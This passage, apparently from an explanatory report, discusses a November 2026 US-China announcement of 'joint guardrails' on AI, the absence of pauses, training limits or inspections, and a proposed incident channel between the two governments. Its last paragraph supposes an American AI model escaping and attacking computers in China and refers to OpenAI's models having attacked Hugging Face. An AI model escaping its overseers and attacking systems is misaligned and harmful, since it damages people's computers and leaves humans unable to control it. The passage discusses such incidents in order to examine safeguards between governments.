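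On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that he told NBC in an interview that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

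By 21 November neither government had announced a pause, a limit on training or any inspections. The promise about military operations would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a weapon's behaviour whether a person approved its use. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, and that America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments apparently see some shared danger, which is a condition of the trust dilemma, but at least the American government still wants to be ahead.

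The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American model escaped and attacked computers in China, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. A prompt and believable warning could prevent that mistake. The channel would work best if each side could check what the other told it, since a government that had ordered such an attack could also call it an accident.
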